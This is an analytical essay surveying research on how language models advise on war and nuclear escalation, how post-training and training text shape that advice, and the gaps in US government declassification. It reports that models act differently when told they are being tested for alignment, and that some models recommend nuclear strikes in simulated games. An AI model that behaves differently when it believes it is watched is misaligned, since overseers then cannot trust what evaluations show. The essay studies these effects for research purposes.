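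The study's results were mixed, although *AI Arms and Influence* summarises them as showing that the models were more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the specialists to prefer holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the specialists to let the AI weapon select targets, though not to let it fire by itself. When the researchers asked for longer simulated discussions, the models chose more aggressive actions, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level and took GPT-4o above it.

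The simulated discussions were poor because the players hardly ever disagreed, even after the researchers told the models that they should. The paper calls this a "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. Someone who used such a simulation to compare how a hawkish cabinet and a dovish one would handle the same crisis would wrongly conclude that the cabinet's views hardly matter.

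A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compares current models with less experienced people. It uses four simulations that instructors had run with students at American universities, and six models received the same briefings and options as the students. Three of the simulations concern the Middle East, the Arctic, and relations between the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group of students had represented one country or organisation and chosen one economic, one security and one political action per round.

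In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to 16% to 33%, little more than chance would predict. Each question had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time.

That doesn't show that the models chose badly. The sample is small, with 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, and the students may not have chosen well themselves. Two groups of students playing the same country might also disagree often, and measuring how often would give a fairer standard for the models. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation over time was not unique to AI. Even as the models escalated, their explanations were mainly about stability, coordination and reducing risk.

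Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their nuclear questions, and they recommend collecting them from experts. They note that experts disagree sharply, so a useful comparison would need a wide range of them. It would also help to ask each expert the same question twice. Nobody knows whether diplomats would do much better than 43% if each answered five times without remembering the earlier answers.

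### Advice to companies

The fourth simulation that Solopova and colleagues used, about the response to a wildfire in the United States, is closer to business. Its roles include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a state power utility, along with government agencies and the Red Cross. The models agreed with the students more often here than in the other three simulations. But in a disaster, everyone has much the same goal, while competitive strategy requires a company to do something its rivals cannot or will not do. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would advise a company on entering a market or cutting its prices.

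A 2026 study in Harvard Business Review called fashionable strategy advice from AI models "trendslop". Fashionable advice can be good, but a model that gave every company the same advice, whatever its circumstances, would be a more serious problem. Researchers could test for this by changing one fact at a time in a company's description, such as its debts, its costs or the number of its competitors. If a model recommended the same long-term investment to a nearly bankrupt firm and a rich one, its advice would not depend on whether the firm could afford it.

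The names of the options would need to change as well, because a model might prefer a plan called "innovation" to one called "cost control" but reverse its choice when both appear as plain lists of actions. Comparing the advice with what happened to real companies would be much harder because of survivorship bias. If competitors all consult the same model, they may all receive the same plan, and even a good plan could then lose its value.

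### When a model can tell that it is taking a test

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) applied this method of changing one fact at a time to decisions about war. Chupilkin asked 20 models to imagine leading a country that is considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy, and to rate their willingness to start it from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors as either high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. A factor's influence is the average rating when it is high minus the average when it is low.

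Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values". (Alignment means making an AI system act in line with human goals and values.) Willingness to start a war fell in all 20 models, from an average of 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. After adjusting for the narrower range of ratings, Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilian victims. If an inspector saw only the answers given with the sentence, the models would seem to be guided mostly by concern for civilians, but an official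 who asked about the same war without it would get advice that depended more on the chance of success.

This result makes low rates of escalation in other tests less reassuring, because a tidy multiple-choice question about nuclear war may also look like a test to a model. It does not show that the models were deceiving anyone, since the sentence was unusually direct and a model could reasonably read it as an instruction to put human values first.

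Presenting a decision as a game can have the opposite effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. Launching them destroys the other country and wins the game. Several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Signs of a test may therefore make a model look safer than it would be in use, while a game may make it look more dangerous. The size of either error in a real ministry is unknown.

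### What an adviser does besides choosing

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers count the choices a model makes. An adviser also has to do other things, for example ask for missing information, explain what could go wrong and suggest options that nobody has listed. None of the five options in the nuclear benchmark resembles Kennedy's secret offer on the missiles in Turkey. Players in Payne's games can announce intentions that differ from their actions, but they have no private channel for offering a trade.

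Pozniak and Sania (*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, 2026) argue that multiple-choice and one-shot tests are useful for narrow tasks but can mislead when treated as measures of overall diplomatic judgement. They searched nearly 80,000 records of research on AI and related subjects, mostly titles and abstracts, and identified only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. The search may have missed papers whose relevance was not obvious from the abstract. Governments also have reasons to keep their own tests secret, and their suppliers have commercial reasons to say little about failures.

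A ministry's system would also differ from the models in these studies. It might have its own instructions, confidential documents and staff who check its work, any of which could make the advice better or worse. The staff might reject a reckless recommendation, or come to rely on the system after it had been right about smaller matters. None of the studies measured whether a model's advice changed a human decision. An experiment could do so by giving teams of officials the same crisis, letting half the teams consult a model, and comparing their decisions. It should also record the options the teams discuss, because a model could affect a decision by omitting one.

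## Is the written record the reason models escalate?

Wargames and benchmarks measure how often models escalate, but not why. Researchers have blamed the texts that models learn from, the goals and rules of the games, and post-training. The fix depends on the cause. A developer might have to change the training corpus, or a ministry might only have to ask its questions differently. Nobody has yet varied these causes separately in one experiment, so the evidence for each is indirect.

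### A literature about threats

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) speculated that scholars of international relations write mostly about how countries escalate, and that models had absorbed this bias from their training data. In each of their games, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to a full nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start and none clearly de-escalated later, whereas people in similar games tend to be more cautious. The researchers added that future experiments needed to test their explanation.

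Jacquelyn Schneider, who took part in that study, later told Politico that models seem to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that "We don't really know why that is." According to The Decoder, her team suspects that models see too few detailed accounts of crises that ended peacefully. The article's example, the Cuban missile crisis, is a poor one, because few crises have had more books written about them. For decades, though, those books gave the wrong explanation of how the crisis ended.

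*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) develops this argument. Classic works on nuclear strategy by authors such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to keep an intense conventional war from turning nuclear, or how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Strategists also write more about winning than about how a country could live with defeat. A model that learned from these works might therefore treat the loss of a province as something a country must prevent, whatever the consequences.

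They also point to a skew in what governments publish. Deterrence works only if adversaries believe the threat, so official statements exaggerate a state's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials and experts discuss the limits of these threats in private, and little of that discussion ends up in training data. A model could learn the public position without learning how exaggerated it is.

Panda and Reddie call this a plausible explanation and admit that nobody really knows how models weigh such texts. They do not count how many documents recommend threats and how many recommend restraint. The classic literature is also less one-sided than their summary suggests. Schelling co-wrote a book on arms control, and Robert Jervis, also on their list, explained how two frightened states can drift into a conflict neither wants.

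Models have clearly learned about that danger. In one of the games in *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude warned of a "classic security dilemma spiral" and de-escalated. In another, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a large nuclear campaign, arguing that rivals everywhere would notice if it backed down. The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its choice, but a shortage of texts about spirals cannot explain why Claude escalated in the second game.

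### Telling one side to win

The game itself may encourage escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe three versions of a wargame they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players controlled Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. In the first version, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

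League and Dawson conclude that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than a model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and they say that so few runs cannot separate their explanation from the one based on the written record. Even if models used nuclear weapons in half of all such games, there would be a one in eight chance of seeing no nuclear use in three games. Their setup also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: his models had goals and chose from a menu of actions. They do not know which difference mattered.

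Rivera and colleagues tested models with and without descriptions of each country's goals. Their main games included these descriptions, even in the scenario they called neutral. One country, Orange, wanted to regain its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions". When they removed the goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no clear change, but they had seldom taken such actions even with the goals. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of the three models.

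The list of options seems to matter less, at least in single questions. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the models proposed 40 alternatives. At least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of these to the answer the model usually chose from the list. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The list could matter more in a long game, where a missing option might remove a way out of the conflict on every turn.

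The rules of a game cannot fully explain escalation, because different models behave differently under the same rules. In one of Payne's games, Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear war within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed restrained throughout the same scenario.

The goal a model is given and the texts it was trained on may also combine to produce escalation. As League and Dawson describe it, Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, but it was not told to use nuclear weapons. The model had to supply the idea that nuclear weapons would help, and it may well have learned that from the strategic literature. But human players given the same order might also use nuclear weapons, so without a human comparison it is hard to say how much of the escalation in the third game needs a special explanation.

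### Does post-training make models more restrained?

Payne suspects that post-training explains part of GPT-5.2's behaviour. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kinds of answers human raters prefer. If raters prefer diplomatic answers, a model could learn to avoid escalation even in games that reward escalating. This would fit GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline. When a deadline made defeat certain, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons but limited its strikes to military targets and never chose all-out nuclear war. Payne concludes that RLHF sets a high threshold for escalation, but that enough pressure can push a model past it.

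Panda and Reddie summarise this hypothesis as the claim that RLHF makes models more inclined to escalate, which nearly reverses its meaning. Payne suggests that one possible cause of the general readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons is the Cold War literature in the corpus, which often treats such weapons as usable. He does not blame post-training for that readiness. He says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the hypothesis about RLHF, because GPT-5.2 may differ from its rivals in other ways.

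A more direct test is to compare a model before and after post-training. Rivera and colleagues tested one base model, GPT-4-Base, and four models trained with RLHF. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, then added up each country's scores for the day. These are their results for the neutral scenario.

| Model | Post-training | Nuclear share of actions | Average escalation score |
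|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | No | 7.08% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Yes | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | Yes | 0% | 4.8 |

The base model used nuclear weapons far more often than the others, while GPT-4, the most closely related model in the table, never did. This supports the view that post-training makes models more restrained. The average scores are less clear evidence, because GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than the base model. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions, and the score adds them up.

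The base model's high rate of nuclear use may reflect confusion more than aggression, so it may not show what the corpus teaches models before developers correct them. Two of the 27 actions were nuclear, so a player choosing at random would pick one 7.4% of the time, close to the base model's rate. The base model's choices were not entirely random, since about a fifth of them were messages, but it often seemed not to understand the task. Asked for its private reasoning, it once wrote out the opening text of *Star Wars* and then started peace negotiations. Another time it wrote that it just wanted peace in the world and launched a full nuclear attack.

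Studies of simpler games suggest that base models can be more cooperative than their post-trained versions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks which choice the small model Llama-3-8B leans towards as it processes the problem. The base version came to favour cooperation almost completely and continued to favour it, while the post-trained version shifted towards betrayal in its final layer of processing. This result covers only one small model and one textbook game, but it counts against the simple idea that pretraining makes models aggressive and post-training makes them peaceful.

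*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for seven families of open models. It tests each family as a base model, after training on examples of good answers, and after further training based on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. In one game, each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. When players could see the last 40 rounds, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, compared with 14% after training on examples and 10% after the further training.

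Again, the base models' behaviour is hard to interpret. With two choices, 54% is close to chance, and the figure hardly changed when the researchers altered how much cooperation was worth. But the base models did not choose at random in every game, since they cooperated about 87% of the time in one that rewarded coordination.

The apparent effect of post-training also depended on the length of the game. In a game where one volunteer had to take a loss for everyone, post-training made models slightly more likely to volunteer in a single decision, but about seven percentage points less likely in repeated play. In all seven model families, the effect shifted toward less volunteering when play was repeated. A developer who tested only single decisions might think the training had made the models more cooperative, and then find the opposite in a long negotiation. These are small models sharing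 invented points, so the results are only a hint about how post-training affects advice in a crisis.

Commercial models also differ in ways that could come from post-training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini betrayed its partners 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini, an earlier model. Anthropic's leading models mostly cooperated even in the final round, when they had nothing more to gain from their partner's goodwill. People typically cooperate in that round only 10% to 20% of the time. The study attributes the models' cooperation to Anthropic's training methods. But companies also train their models on different text and change it between versions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that separating these causes would require an experiment that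 varies them in combination.

### Reasoning in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, by Rian Touchent, comes closer to isolating an effect of language. Touchent gave nine models the last move in a nuclear game that one side can win by launching, with their country losing, level or already winning. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times.

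When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When its country was winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When its country was losing, it launched at least 90% of the time in both languages. Gemini Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning (13%, compared with 53% in English). Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

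Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using Sonnet in the situation where its country was already winning.

| Prompt | Instructed to reason in | Launch rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

The first two rows use the same English prompt apart from the name of the language, so a faulty translation cannot explain the difference between them. The rules and goals of the game were also the same, so something Sonnet had learned about reasoning in Japanese must have changed its advice. But telling Sonnet to do all its analysis in English also more than doubled its launch rate, from 40% in the English runs without that instruction.

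Touchent suggests that people write about nuclear weapons differently in Japanese. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and things exposed to the atomic bombs, and Japanese Wikipedia has articles on *hibaku* pianos and streetcars that have no English equivalent. When the country in the scenario was already winning, 80% of Sonnet's explanations in Japanese mentioned moral concerns or harm to people, or called a strike excessive, compared with 43% in English.

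This evidence fits the idea that the written record shapes advice, but other explanations remain possible. Touchent could not inspect any model's training data. Post-training can also differ between languages, and might have taught Sonnet to be more cautious in Japanese. Sonnet's launches when it was winning also fell to zero in French, although France has never suffered a nuclear attack. Gemini Pro launched every time in French. The word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 explanations. The models that launched in nearly every run had presumably also learned from Japanese texts, so those texts are not enough to produce restraint.

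For a better test, researchers could train copies of one model with and without Japanese writing about the atomic bombings, keep everything else the same, and repeat the game. Waight and colleagues used a similar method to show that articles scripted by the Chinese government can change a model's answers about politics.

### Why France kept invading Russia

League and Dawson also ran a set of Napoleonic wargames. France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, whatever had happened earlier. They describe this as recitation, meaning that the model repeats a familiar sequence of events instead of working out what to do in the current situation. They connect it with earlier research showing that models do worse on tasks when the usual conditions change.

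This is the most direct sign of the written record's influence in any of these games, but it isn't the bias that Panda and Reddie describe. Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia, and nearly every account of the campaign treats it as a disaster. The model apparently knew what France did in 1812 and repeated it, without learning from those accounts that the invasion was a mistake.

A model that recites the written record can therefore escalate or show restraint, depending on which event it recognises. It will go to war if it recites the July 1914 crisis, but not if it recites the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Adding more books about peaceful settlements to the training data might make a model more peaceful only in crises that resemble the ones in those books.

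Changing the names of countries does not always prevent this. Rivera and colleagues based their countries on real ones and named them after colours, but Pink is easy to recognise as Taiwan because Red considers it a renegade province. A model that has Red threaten Pink could be reasoning about the game or repeating news coverage of China and Taiwan.

To find out where recitation stops, League and Dawson propose starting with a scenario that matches history exactly and then changing it step by step. In the Napoleonic game, for example, a researcher could first shrink France's army, then add a peace treaty with Russia, then add a revolt in Paris. If France still invaded after all three changes, the model would not be responding to the game. League and Dawson expect models to be less likely to recite when they are given more detail about the state of the game.

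### How to separate the causes

League and Dawson's first priority is an experiment with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. It would vary whether the players set their own goals or receive them, and whether they choose from a menu or write their own moves. They estimate that it would take a few hundred games. A standard formula for the number of games needed in each condition gives a similar figure:

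n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of nuclear use the researchers want to tell apart, and the constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 20% and 40%, n is about 78, so the four combinations of goals and moves would need a little over 300 games.

That experiment could test whether the game matters, but researchers would have to train their own models to test whether the corpus or post-training does. They could prepare two corpora of the same size and quality, one with the usual mix of strategic writing and one with more material on restraint, negotiation and accepting losses. After pretraining, each model would receive one of two kinds of post-training. One would teach it only to follow instructions, which would avoid the confusion seen in GPT-4-Base, and the other would also reward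 harmless answers.

The researchers would start from one combination and change the corpus, the post-training, the goal and the move format one at a time. Playing 78 games with the starting combination and 78 with each of the four changes would take 390 games. Every model should face the same scripted opponent. Otherwise, a change to the model also changes the opponent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues dealt with this problem in some of their tests by showing different models the same record of past rounds. People who judge the free-form moves should not know which model wrote them.

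Changing one thing at a time can still mislead if the causes reinforce each other. Suppose the experiment produced these invented rates of nuclear use:

| Corpus | Players set their own goals | One side told to win |
|---|---|---|
| More material on restraint | 5% | 30% |
| Usual mix | 10% | 70% |

The difference between the corpora would be 5 percentage points in games without a set goal and 40 points in games where one side had orders to win. A team that ran only games without a set goal might decide that the corpus hardly matters. To catch the larger difference, the team would have to test all 16 combinations of the four factors, which would take about 1,250 games.

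The number of trained models matters as well as the number of games. Two models trained on the same corpus can turn out differently by chance, and League and Dawson point out that repeating games with one model makes the result more precise without removing the error this causes. The researchers would therefore need to train several models on each corpus. That would probably cost far more than the games, and would limit the experiment to fairly small models.

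### What companies do not disclose

Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on the models that governments are most likely to use, because outsiders cannot remove a set of texts and retrain the model. They also cannot count how many documents about threats and about restraint a commercial model learned from, or check whether its post-training included wargames. Jensen and colleagues write that they cannot explain why their eight models differ, because the companies do not disclose their training data and procedures.

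The companies could do all of this, and they could do some partial checks without publishing the corpus. For example, a company could let an outside researcher search the corpus for a list of crises and report how often each one appears. It could also test its base models on the same wargames as its finished products.

Researchers can test this more directly with some open models. Liu and colleagues used OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and copies of the model from several stages of training. A researcher could measure how much of that data concerns coercion, train a version on a different mix, and compare the two versions' advice. League and Dawson prefer models that researchers can store on their own computers, because a company may update a commercial model in the middle of a study. But they acknowledge that decision-makers may be using the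 newest commercial models, so researchers would still have to check whether the results hold for those.

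## Can declassification or training on secret files fill the gaps?

AI training corpora contain few recent government files because most of those files are still secret. Governments could release more of them, which would make them available for training any model. They could also train special models on the secret files and keep those models secret too. The United States is slowly releasing files, and the Pentagon has discussed training models on secret ones.

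### How an American file becomes public

Most secret files that the government means to keep permanently are due for automatic declassification when they are 25 years old. The process is not entirely automatic, because agencies usually review the files before the deadline for anything they can exempt, and may have to send papers containing another agency's information to that agency too. A file that passes then stays in the National Archives until somebody catalogues it and perhaps scans it, so it can still be inaccessible to a language model.

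People can also request particular files under the Freedom of Information Act, and sue if an agency refuses. Alternatively, they can request a mandatory declassification review, which makes an agency look again at a specific secret document, and they can eventually appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. Both procedures favour subjects that are already well known, because people seldom ask for files on an event they have never heard of.

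The third route is *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series in which State Department historians publish selected documents from across the government. It began in 1861 and now has more than 550 volumes, with over 300,000 documents that anyone can read online. After the 1989 volume on Iran left out the CIA's part in the 1953 coup, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" record within 30 years of the events. This is probably the most useful of the three routes for language models, because the documents are clean, searchable text with notes on where each came from.

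### Forty-six volumes in the queue

The Federation of American Scientists' *Covert Action is Prominent in Carter Admin History*, an article on the volumes about Jimmy Carter's presidency, noted that the series had never met its deadline. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States* for 2025, issued in February 2026, 46 volumes were in declassification review, and 25 of them had been there for five years or more. The department published two complete volumes and three chapters of another in 2025. At two volumes a year, clearing those 46 would take 23 years, even if no more were added.

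One of the two volumes covers the START I treaty of July 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. That volume is the first of 33 planned on the presidency of George H. W. Bush. He left office in January 1993, so all 33 were due by early 2023.

The law gives other agencies 120 days to review a volume, but the State Department says that many reviews take a decade or more. Reviewers handle information requests, lawsuits and special release projects before the series. Papers on the military use of nuclear weapons take especially long to review. The department complains that the Energy Department and parts of the Pentagon have refused to release information that meets the official criteria, even though some of the programmes are obsolete and some details are already public. It expects volumes on nuclear policy to continue to be delayed. Researchers have tested models' advice on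 nuclear crises more than on almost any other strategic subject, and the official record on nuclear policy is unusually late.

The government must also acknowledge a covert operation before the historians can print papers about it. From the early 1990s, a panel of officials from the State Department, the CIA and the National Security Council made these decisions. It acknowledged more than 40 covert activities, but its review added at least a year to each volume that needed its approval. In 2015 the CIA agreed to acknowledge four more, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but a spokesman declined to say what they were.

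In 2016 the process effectively stopped, which held up volumes on several presidencies. The State Department tried a new procedure in 2025, and the National Security Council acknowledged seven operations, which the department's report doesn't name. That is progress after nine years, but an acknowledgement only allows the agencies to start reviewing the documents.

The volume on the Congo shows how much a late release can add. Earlier volumes had left out the covert action there. The department published documents on it after a review of nearly twenty years. They cover a CIA programme that lasted almost seven years and at first aimed to remove Patrice Lumumba from power, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Two-Decade Review Yields History of Covert Action in Congo* reports. Someone who had relied on the earlier volumes would have explained Lumumba's fall by Congolese politics alone.

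Officials can also withdraw records they have published. The Washington Post's *State Department deleted records about risk of inadvertent nuclear war* (November 2025) describes how its writer found that documents had disappeared from the online series without explanation. A model whose developer had copied the site earlier could still have learned from them, while a newer model might have only the reports of their removal.

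### The dismissed committee

An advisory committee of outside scholars is supposed to oversee this work, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in the spring of 2025. The committee still exists in law, and a federal notice later that year dealt with who should manage it, under the heading *State Dept Hands Off Historical Docs Committee Management Duties* (PolicyRisk). The State Department's report on the series for 2025 does not mention the committee.

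Besides advising on editing, the committee used its annual reports to tell the public about the four operations of 2015 and the delays that the panel caused. More than 50 members of the public attended the open session of its December 2024 meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's *December 2024* (2024). Without an independent committee, outsiders depend on the department's own account of how well it complies with the law.

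According to the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 22 Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the committee must also review a random sample of State Department records still classified after 30 years. Very few people outside government ever see such a sample. If the members published even rough totals, such as how many of the papers concerned covert action, failed talks or personal information, historians could estimate how the open files differ from the closed ones.

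### What the 9/11 Commission read

The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000, can recommend files for release but cannot release them. For several years it has asked for two sets of papers that the 9/11 Commission compiled. One is a 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefings reported about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The other contains records of 17 interviews. The Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) notes that the Commission wanted its records released as fully as possible.

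The board's one notable success came in November 2022, when the government released the record of the interview with President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney. The interviews with the CIA director George Tenet, the counter-terrorism adviser Richard Clarke and three others on the board's list are still secret. The board wrote to President Trump about them on 30 June 2026, and the appeals panel is now reviewing both sets, according to the board's blog post *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026).

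The board asked for the summary because reviewing all the underlying briefings would involve a lot of sensitive material from many agencies. This compromise is sensible, but learning from the summary would give a skewed picture. After the attacks, its compilers picked out the reports on al-Qaeda, which the president had received among warnings about many other countries and groups. Most of those warnings came to nothing. A reader of the summary could easily conclude that the danger was obvious, and might then advise a government to act on every similar warning.

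### The dispute over presidential records

Declassification cannot recover records that the White House failed to keep. Until the 1970s, American presidents owned their papers. When Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, a federal official agreed to give him custody of more than 40 million pages and hundreds of tapes, and to allow the tapes' eventual destruction. Congress overrode the agreement with a law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1977. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 then made later presidents' official records public property (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*, 2026). The public can request these records five years after a president leaves office, but the president can restrict access to some kinds for up to 12 years.

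On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act is unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply" with it. The office's opinions bind the executive branch by custom, but not the courts. The office argued that the Constitution gives Congress no power to regulate a president's papers, and that Congress had not regulated them for most of American history. The Congressional Research Service replies that the office never addressed what may be the best basis for the act, Congress's power to make rules about government property.

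The American Historical Association (2026), which sued to enforce the act, reports that the White House told its staff the next day that keeping records was voluntary. It also told them not to keep text messages except in narrow circumstances. Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that on 20 May Judge John Bates held that the act is probably constitutional and ordered White House staff to obey it while the case continues. His order does not cover the president, the vice president or the National Archives, according to Blackburn's *Former US archivists warn that Trump’s effort to ignore records law*.

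The administration appealed, and three judges heard the case on 16 October. They pressed the administration's lawyer on how far a president's control over his papers could go (Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the May order remained in force.

The administration says it is preserving the "lion's share" of the records because it keeps the work staff do on White House phones. Even if that is true, the small share that is missing could include records of some of the most important decisions, because staff may move a conversation to a private phone or an encrypted app when the subject is delicate.

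### Why governments keep secrets

Some secrecy protects people. An informant who helped the United States at 25 could still be alive 50 years later, and so could relatives in the same country. The law on the *Foreign Relations* series lets officials withhold papers if releasing them would endanger a living source or damage current diplomatic talks. If a government reveals what an ally told it in confidence, the ally may share less in the future.

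Officials may also advise more honestly if they know their words will stay private for a while. John Bailey, the Justice Department's lawyer, told the appeal judges that a future president could use the records to embarrass a predecessor's staff. Judge Cornelia Pillard called this "such a sad and such a partisan view", and Judge Patricia Millett asked how presidents had received reliable advice under the act for decades, according to Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026).

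Millett's question is a good one, but there is some historical support for Bailey's view. President Kennedy taped his advisers when presidents owned their papers and could decide what happened to them. No president since Nixon is known to have taped meetings so routinely. Historians used Kennedy's recordings to correct *Thirteen Days*, and he might never have made them under today's rules.

The effect of a release rule therefore depends on how officials respond to it. In simple terms,

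share of decisions readers can study = share written down × share kept × share released

Suppose that officials write down 80% of important decisions, archives keep 90% of those records, and governments release 30% of what survives. Readers can then study about 22% of the decisions. If the government doubles the release rate to 60% but officials grow cautious and write down only 50%, the share rises to 27%. If they write down only 40%, the share stays at 22% even though the release rate has doubled. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much officials hold back.

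Artificial intelligence has given supporters of secrecy a newer argument. Judge Justin Walker asked whether a foreign adversary could use AI to mine stored presidential records. Papers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined, and AI makes them easier to combine. The statisticians who studied the WikiLeaks cables used only serial numbers to estimate how many cables the State Department had sent. This is a reason to be careful with large sets of recent files, but it hardly justifies withholding a single memo about a weapon the army scrapped in 1970.

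People inside government also need old files. Six former heads of the National Archives told the appeals court that an incoming president's national security advisers request preserved records more often than anyone else. Former senior security officials also sided with the historians (Foster, Zelinsky and Armstrong (2026), in *Brief for Former Senior National Security Officials as Amici Curiae*).

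### Letting software do the reviewing

Agencies hope software can reduce the backlog. A typical system learns from documents that people have already reviewed, then scores each new one by how likely it is to contain something secret. Reviewers read the documents with high scores and release most of the rest after a quick check. The CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board several tools in July 2025, and a research laboratory at the University of Maryland was testing AI models on real government data. The board gives no accuracy figures for the CIA's tools or the laboratory's models.

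Among older State Department cables, the algorithms of Souza and colleagues found 90% of the classified ones and wrongly flagged just under 11% of the others. Suppose a similar system reviewed a million papers, 5% of which still contained a real secret.

| | Contains a secret | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a human reviewer | 45,000 | 104,500 | 149,500 |
| Cleared for release | 5,000 | 845,500 | 850,500 |
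| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Human reviewers would have to read only 15% of the papers, but the system would release 5,000 secrets, and an agency might consider even one intolerable. To catch more secrets, the agency could lower the threshold for flagging papers, but its reviewers would then have to read many more harmless ones.

A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of this trade-off. The system in the table classifies about 89% of the papers correctly, but a program that released everything would be right about 95% of the time. State Department officials have reported that software matched human reviewers at least 97% of the time in a pilot on cables from the 1990s. Judging that result would require knowing how many cables the reviewers had withheld and how many of those the software missed.

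Software can also match the reviewers' decisions and still be wrong. If the reviewers have been too cautious for decades, the software will learn to be too cautious in the same way, and its mistakes could follow a pattern. In the 1970s, for example, officials classified cables about the Middle East far more often than those about Latin America. Software that learned this pattern would tend to hold back harmless papers about Egypt and release similar ones about Peru.

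### Does selective release create a new skew?

Even without software, governments seldom release files at random, because they respond to lawsuits, anniversaries and public controversies. For example, public interest in who killed John F. Kennedy led to the release of files that also revealed much about CIA operations. They included an internal report on the 1961 killing of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo and a history of the agency's work in the Western Hemisphere up to 1965 (National Security Archive's *CIA Covert Ops*). If a model's training data on covert action came from these files, it would include far more about Latin America in the early 1960s than about Asia in the 1980s.

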